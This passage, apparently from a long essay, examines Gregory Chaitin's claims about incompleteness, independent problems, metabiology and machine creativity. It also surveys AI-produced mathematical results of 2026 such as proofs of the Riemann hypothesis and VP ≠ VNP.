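The checkers could have errors, and AI systems found several in 2026. Joachim Breitner therefore supervised Claude in writing a checker, con-leche, and a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that people used con-leche when they rushed to check Alpöge's proof. Con-leche's consistency proof assumes that a form of set theory is consistent (de Moura 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Some such assumption is unavoidable, but it is much weaker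 than assuming the Riemann hypothesis itself.

### Fermat's Last Theorem and P ≠ NP

Chaitin had also believed that Fermat's Last Theorem was unprovable. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles completed its proof in 1994 with help from Richard Taylor, and Xena reports that Anthropic has since translated a proof into 13 million lines of Lean.

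Solved problems are usually poor evidence about how common independence is, because an independent problem would stay unsolved. Chaitin singled out these two while they were still open, so they are a fairer test, and both results count against his view. Two cases cannot establish how many other open problems are independent, but they do show that a long history of failed attempts, even with strong evidence that a statement is true, is a poor sign that its proof needs a new axiom.

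His other candidate, P ≠ NP, remains open. It states that for some problems a computer can check a proposed answer quickly but cannot find one quickly. "Quickly" means the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the length of the input. Many results in computer science already assume P ≠ NP or something stronger, and researchers state the assumption, as number theorists did with the Riemann hypothesis.

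The argument that independence implies truth does not work for P ≠ NP. Disproving P ≠ NP would require a quick method that gives the right answer for every input, and no finite calculation can check every input. Somebody might therefore prove P ≠ NP independent without showing whether it is true.

Chaitin pointed to a 2003 paper in which Newton da Costa and Francisco Doria argued that ZFC, if consistent, cannot prove a version of P ≠ NP based on what they called an "exotic" definition. This definition is equivalent to the ordinary one, but ZFC cannot prove the equivalence, so their result does not show that the ordinary P ≠ NP is unprovable in ZFC. As with Solovay's computer and the digits of Ω, what ZFC can prove depends on how one describes the object.

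Chaitin also mentioned Charles Bennett and John Gill's theorem that P and NP differ with probability one if computers can consult a random oracle, which answers each question as if by tossing a coin. This is weak evidence about ordinary computers, because a random oracle also separates the classes IP and PSPACE with probability one, yet Adi Shamir proved that they are the same without an oracle.

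Chaitin's bad luck with examples does not affect his theorems. His limit on how many bits of Ω a set of axioms can determine does not prevent even a small set from settling a particular conjecture such as the Riemann hypothesis or Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorems never implied that either conjecture was independent; that was his guess about which questions incompleteness affects.

### The continuum hypothesis and projective determinacy

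Chaitin had earlier listed many more examples, but by 2023, in *Philosophical Mathematics*, he called the continuum hypothesis the only example of incompleteness that was not artificial. Cantor's hypothesis is that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. If ZFC is consistent, it can neither disprove the hypothesis, as Gödel showed in the 1930s, nor prove it, as Paul Cohen showed in 1963.

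Chaitin conceded too much here. In 1974 Saharon Shelah proved that ZFC cannot settle a problem from algebra that J. H. C. Whitehead had posed about the structure of certain infinite groups. ZFC also cannot settle a question Irving Kaplansky asked about algebras of continuous functions. Mathematicians outside logic had asked both questions for their own reasons. But both, like the continuum hypothesis, involve very general infinite sets or functions, and neither is about whole numbers.

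A new axiom might not give a satisfying answer to such questions. Feferman thought the continuum hypothesis was inherently vague, because mathematicians have no definite idea of what an arbitrary set of real numbers is. Other set theorists think it has a definite answer but disagree about what it is. The usual large cardinal axioms do not settle the question.

Projective determinacy is a better example for Chaitin, who has said that set theorists adopted it as a new axiom. In the games it covers, two players take turns choosing whole numbers forever, and the first player wins if the resulting infinite sequence belongs to a set fixed in advance. The axiom states that one of the players has a winning strategy whenever the set is projective, meaning that one can build it from simple sets by repeatedly taking projections (shadows) and complements. Most sets of real numbers that mathematicians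 define explicitly are projective.

The axiom answers many questions about these sets that ZFC leaves open. It implies, for example, that every projective set of real numbers has a well-defined length and that none is a counterexample to the continuum hypothesis. It also has support of the kind Gödel wanted. In 1970 Donald Martin used a large cardinal to prove determinacy for a class of sets that includes the Borel sets, which are the simpler projective sets. Five years later he proved the Borel case in ZFC alone. In the 1980s Martin and Steel derived projective determinacy from the existence of infinitely many Woodin cardinals, another kind of large cardinal.

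Chaitin's claim that set theorists have adopted projective determinacy is therefore partly right. Many, especially those who study sets of real numbers, believe it is true and regard its consequences as facts. But it is not one of the standard axioms. Mathematicians still state it, or the large cardinal axioms that imply it, as an assumption, and some set theorists doubt that there is a single correct way to extend ZFC. Those who accept the large cardinal axioms can prove projective determinacy, so for them it is a theorem by Chaitin's own definition. It is still the closest mathematicians have come to accepting an axiom for its fruitful consequences, as he recommends. Set theorists began to explore those consequences in the 1960s, before he proved his first incompleteness theorem, and program-size complexity played no part in their case for the axiom.

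## Whether the argument limits what computers can create

Set theorists came to accept projective determinacy by judging its consequences, and they did not find it by following a procedure. Chaitin has given different answers at different times about whether a computer could do this kind of creative work.

### Chaitin on machines, 1982 to 2023

In 1982 Chaitin was hopeful about AI in mathematics. The computer scientists John McCarthy and Jacob Schwartz had convinced him that Gödel's theorem is no obstacle to a practical AI system based on formal logic. He pictured such a system as an intelligent proof checker. He thought mathematicians and logicians had been wrong to let the theorem discourage them from formalizing mathematics, and said computer scientists had meanwhile carried on the work "covertly".

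In *The Limits of Mathematics*, Chaitin uses computers mostly as tools for experiments, and *The Unknowable* is similarly practical. In his notice in Calude and Mullin, Calude points out that readers can play with the basic proof in LISP.

By 2017 Chaitin was calling creativity "by definition uncomputable" in an interview, Why Are We Here's *Gregory Chaitin*, because if we knew how to do it, it would not be creative. He detested the idea that people are just machines but did not claim to know that it was false: "Maybe we are machines. What do I know?" He thought it better for people to believe they are not machines even if they are, which is a view about what is good for us rather than what computers can do.

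He was firmer in 2021, in conversations with Robert J. Marks, who directs a centre that argues machines will never match some human abilities. In Mind Matters' *The Chaitin Interview III*, he said that human beings "will always be better at creativity", and compared computers to steam shovels, which outdo people at some jobs without making them obsolete. He said that proof checkers were improving, but that checking a proof was enormously different from originating one, and that computers were "not doing wonderful new mathematics". He called WolframAlpha, his friend Stephen Wolfram's question-answering system, a genuine AI, but did not consider it creative because a team of people, not the system itself, had programmed it.

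Two years later, in *Philosophical Mathematics*, Chaitin described neural networks as a "momentous paradigm shift" from the hand-written algorithms his book was about. Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI, used to provoke people by saying that humans were creating a silicon-based life-form to replace them, and Chaitin now considered this a real possibility. He wondered whether artificial superintelligences might answer the questions about incompleteness he had spent his life on, and whether people would understand the answers, since explaining them might be like lecturing to an ant on Goethe's *Faust*. He still hoped machines would not replace people, and suggested that a direct link between brains and computers might allow a symbiosis.

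Chaitin made this change because the success of neural networks impressed him, not because of a new theorem. A neural network on an ordinary computer is still a program, so everything he had proved about programs applies to it.

He also borrowed a comparison from his wife, the philosopher Virginia Chaitin, that a person facing a superintelligence is like a mind with a weak oracle trying to follow a mind with a stronger one. Turing had described an endless series of oracles, each able to solve the halting problem for programs that use the weaker ones. But an AI program has no oracle, so it stays on the lowest level of Turing's series no matter how fast it runs or how much it knows. The comparison therefore works only as a metaphor.

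### If it is an algorithm, can it be creative?

Chaitin explained why he doubted machine creativity in Mind Matters' *Why Human Creativity Is Not Computable*, also from 2021. He argued that when somebody writes a program for a kind of creative work, the work becomes mechanical and what counts as creative shifts a little further on, because "if it's an algorithm, it's not creative, right?" He compared this to the paradox of the first uninteresting number, which is interesting because it is the first.

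This is a definition, as he had said in 2017, so studying computers could not confirm or refute it. It also equates procedures that people understand with procedures that machines carry out. Chaitin's reason is that creativity is "what we don't know how to do", but nobody knows, in that sense, how a large neural network finds a proof. Its developers wrote the training procedure that adjusted its billions of numerical weights, but they can explain only part of what those weights do. By Chaitin's reasoning, such a program could be creative until somebody worked out its method.

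The definition also implies that if human brains follow an undiscovered algorithm, Euler and Ramanujan were never creative. Chaitin grants that we may be machines, so he would presumably rather give up the definition than accept this conclusion.

Marks offered him a more usable standard, the Lovelace test proposed by the philosopher and computer scientist Selmer Bringsjord. In Marks's wording, a program is creative if and only if it does something outside the "intent or explanation" of its programmer. Marks believed in 2021 that no program had passed. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a hard case for Marks, since Alpöge intended Claude to find a proof but could not at first fully explain the result. Whether Claude passes depends on whether it is enough for a result to fall outside either the programmer's intent or the programmer's explanation, and on whether explaining the result must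 include explaining how the network arrived at it.

### Metabiology

Chaitin does not think his paradox rules out a mathematical theory of creativity. He can prove that most strings are incompressible without being able to identify a long incompressible one, and he suggests that one might similarly prove theorems about creativity without having a recipe for it. His first attempt at such a theory is metabiology, the subject of his book *Proving Darwin* (2012).

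The model has a single organism, a program that calculates one whole number. The bigger the number, the fitter the organism. A mutation is also a program, chosen by coin tosses as in the definition of Ω. It takes the current organism as input and outputs a new one, and it may rewrite the whole organism. The new organism replaces the old one only if it calculates a bigger number. Some mutations never produce an organism, and some organisms never halt, so an oracle has to screen out both.

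Chaitin measures progress by the Busy Beaver number BB(N), the largest number that any program of up to N bits can output. It grows faster than any computable function of N. Blind search, which ignores the current organism and tries a new random program each time, takes about 2^N attempts to reach BB(N). A designer who always picks the best mutation needs about N. Random evolution needs between N² and N³. For N = 1,000, that is between a million and a billion attempts, compared with about 10^301 for blind search.

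The proof relies on Ω. An organism can contain an estimate of Ω, run all programs until the total probability of those that have halted reaches the estimate, and then output a number bigger than any of theirs. One useful series of mutations adds 1/2 to the estimate, then 1/4, then 1/8 and so on. If the new estimate is no greater than Ω, the organism runs longer and can output a bigger number. If the estimate is too high, the total never reaches it, so the organism runs forever and the oracle rejects it. For the toy computer whose Ω is 0.0011 in binary, a designer starting from zero would find that the first two mutations fail, because 0.1 and 0.01 are too high, and the next two succeed. Writing 0 for each failure and 1 for each success gives the binary digits of Ω.

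Finding the same mutations at random takes longer, but not prohibitively longer, because each has a short description. The mutation that adds 2^(−k) has to specify only k, which takes little more than log₂ k bits, so it occurs slightly less often than once in every k attempts. Adding the waiting times for every k up to N gives N² times a slowly growing factor.

The random mutations in this process supply only guesses, and the oracle supplies the information about which guesses are right. The process therefore may not show creativity without a mind, even though nothing in it understands anything. In one chapter of *Philosophical Mathematics*, Chaitin accepts that the new information comes from the oracle, which he follows Virginia Chaitin in identifying with the organism's environment. Three chapters later he writes that evolution in the model comes from "intrinsic, endogenous creativity"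 and not from adaptation to the environment, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier claim.

Since no algorithm can do the oracle's job, no computer can run the model. A time limit on every organism could replace the oracle, but each organism could then name only numbers that it can output within the limit, and its fitness would stay below a computable ceiling. The theorem about N² and N³ therefore describes what chance could achieve with the oracle's help, and gives no reason to think that a brain or natural selection has such help.

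A program can suggest proofs by any method, and a checker such as Lean can reject the invalid ones. New axioms are harder to screen because no algorithm can tell in general whether a proposed axiom is true.

### From "no fixed system" to "no machine"

Chaitin's limit on provable bits of Ω applies to a program that contains all its information from the start and asserts only truths. A computer need not meet either condition. Turing pointed out in a 1947 lecture that a machine cannot be both infallible and intelligent, but that the theorems behind this limit do not determine how intelligent a fallible machine could be. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) added that nobody had proved the human intellect free of the limits that apply to machines. It also proposed building a machine that would learn as a child does.

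Allowing a computer to make mistakes changes what it can compute. A very short program generates the sums that rise towards Ω. If a computer runs this program and keeps announcing its current guess for every bit, each guess may change many times, but it eventually becomes right and stays right. Hilary Putnam and E. Mark Gold studied this kind of trial-and-error computation in 1965. The computer has no general way to determine when a bit has settled, so its guesses do not prove the bits' values, and Chaitin's theorem stands. But a mathematician who adopts an axiom and is ready to withdraw it is in much the same position.

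A computer can also take in new information from measurements, a library of mathematics or a person who suggests an axiom. The bound must then include everything the computer has taken in, and it quickly becomes too large to matter. A network with 100 billion weights of 16 bits each may contain up to 1.6 trillion bits. If it receives no further information, it cannot prove more than about that many bits of Ω, whatever method it uses. The same kind of limit would apply to a mathematician whose mind is computable.

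Even going beyond a given formal system is easy to automate. An algorithm can take any sound system that includes enough arithmetic, construct Gödel's unprovable statement for it, add that statement as an axiom and repeat the process with the new system. In 1944 the logician Emil Post used the word "creative" for sets with a closely related property. The set of halting programs is an example. Given any program that lists only non-halting programs, an algorithm can find a non-halting program missing from the list.

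The difficulty begins after infinitely many rounds, when one has to invent names for the later stages to continue. No single algorithm can supply all these names, and Chaitin calls inventing them an "inherently creative, open-ended task". Nobody has shown that people can keep inventing them without limit either.

The theorems establish a limit on machines alone only if human thought is not computable. The physicist Roger Penrose argues that it is not in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). If a formal axiomatic system captured every method of proof that mathematicians can recognize as sound, he argues, they would see that the system is consistent, and therefore that its Gödel statement is true. But the system cannot prove that statement, so it would not capture all their methods. Penrose suggests that quantum effects in tiny structures in brain cells allow people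 to do what no computer can.

The weak step is the assumption that mathematicians would see that the system is consistent. If a mathematician's mind were a program, it might be far too complicated for the mathematician to recognize, let alone prove consistent. Confidence is not enough either, since Gottlob Frege was confident of his axioms until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them. If somebody tells the mathematician that the system is consistent, a computer given the same information can draw the same conclusion. In a 1951 lecture, Gödel concluded more cautiously that either the mind surpasses every machine or there are questions about whole numbers that the mind can never answer. He believed the first, but did not think he had proved it.

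Chaitin recalls in Mind Matters that he once asked Penrose, at a conference in Cambridge, whether he thought people had a divine spark that computers lack, and that Penrose replied, a little annoyed, "Not at all". Marks says that Penrose draws on Chaitin's work, but Chaitin himself has not made Penrose's argument, and without it he has no theorem that favours people over machines.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks Penrose was wrong, and says most experts agree. In *LLMs and self-referentiality*, Aaronson (2026) observes that AI systems now outperform most people at most intellectual tasks that are well-defined enough to judge, even though nobody had to build self-reference into them. They can discuss Gödel's theorem better than most people as a by-product of their training. Penrose could reply that such systems only imitate understanding, but if they can prove major theorems that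 way, then proving them is no evidence that mathematicians' brains do something uncomputable.

### What AI had created by late 2026

Chaitin's 2021 remark about wonderful new mathematics is out of date, partly because of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Two other results from the same autumn involve comparably famous problems.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can develop infinite speeds. In September, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours. How much the agents invented is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work he did with Alpöge, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November, Buckmaster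 and Alpöge released their own heavily AI-assisted proof, which needs no outside force.

The other result, VP ≠ VNP, is an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. It compares the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, too, the permanent is the determinant with every minus sign changed to a plus. The determinant can be calculated quickly, but AI-written proofs from Anthropic and OpenAI, released in November, show that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

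Both VP ≠ VNP proofs have Lean versions, so they follow from axioms that people fixed in advance, and Hilbert's theorem-printing machine would eventually have reached them. The hard part was finding them among an astronomical number of useless arguments in less than the age of the universe, and incompleteness was not the obstacle. Chaitin's theory ignores running time, so it does not measure that kind of difficulty. Much of what people call creativity in mathematics lies in overcoming it, and a fixed set of axioms leaves plenty of room for that.

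Sceptics of AI creativity have shifted their attention from proving theorems to posing questions. Within a week of the news about the Riemann hypothesis, a fellow researcher told the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström that AI is incapable of genuine creativity, and that this is why no AI has independently posed a question on a par with Riemann's. Häggström (2026), in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, calls this moving the goalposts. Chaitin's distinction in 2021 was between checking proofs and originating them, so the demand for a question as important as Riemann's does go beyond it. Hardly any human mathematician has met that demand. Still, posing good questions and inventing concepts are a large part of mathematics, and success at proving theorems does not guarantee success at either.

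Computers contributed conjectures and concepts well before 2026, though on a smaller scale. In the 1980s Siemion Fajtlowicz's program Graffiti produced conjectures about networks of points and lines. One was that the average distance between points in a connected network is never greater than the size of the largest set of points, no two of which are directly joined. Fan Chung proved it in 1988.

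In the late 1990s Simon Colton's program HR came up with refactorable numbers, whose number of divisors is one of their divisors. The number 12 qualifies because it has six divisors, and 6 is one of them. Two mathematicians had already defined the same numbers in 1990, but HR found them independently. Joshua Zelinsky later proved some of the conjectures Colton published about them.

In a 2021 project by the AI company DeepMind, a neural network detected a pattern in data about knots, and people interpreted it. The network learned to predict one property of a knot from others that seemed unrelated, and the researchers worked out which of these mattered most. The mathematicians András Juhász and Marc Lackenby used this to form a conjecture, found counterexamples, and proved a corrected version.

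In Epoch AI's *AI can now do math. But can it ask good questions?*, the mathematician Ken Ono says that AI still struggles with creative leaps. He compares these leaps to the "hallucinations" that people mock AI for, and says that mathematicians at their best also hallucinate and are occasionally right. If so, AI systems may have more trouble recognizing good ideas than producing bold ones.

Graffiti, HR and DeepMind's network all worked with existing axioms. A computer can easily propose new ones, even at random, but choosing good ones takes skill. It could apply part of Gödel's test for an axiom by adding a candidate to Lean's library, looking for new proofs of theorems already there, and measuring how much shorter they are than the existing ones. People would still have to decide which theorems matter, but none of Chaitin's results prevents a computer from learning to judge that too.
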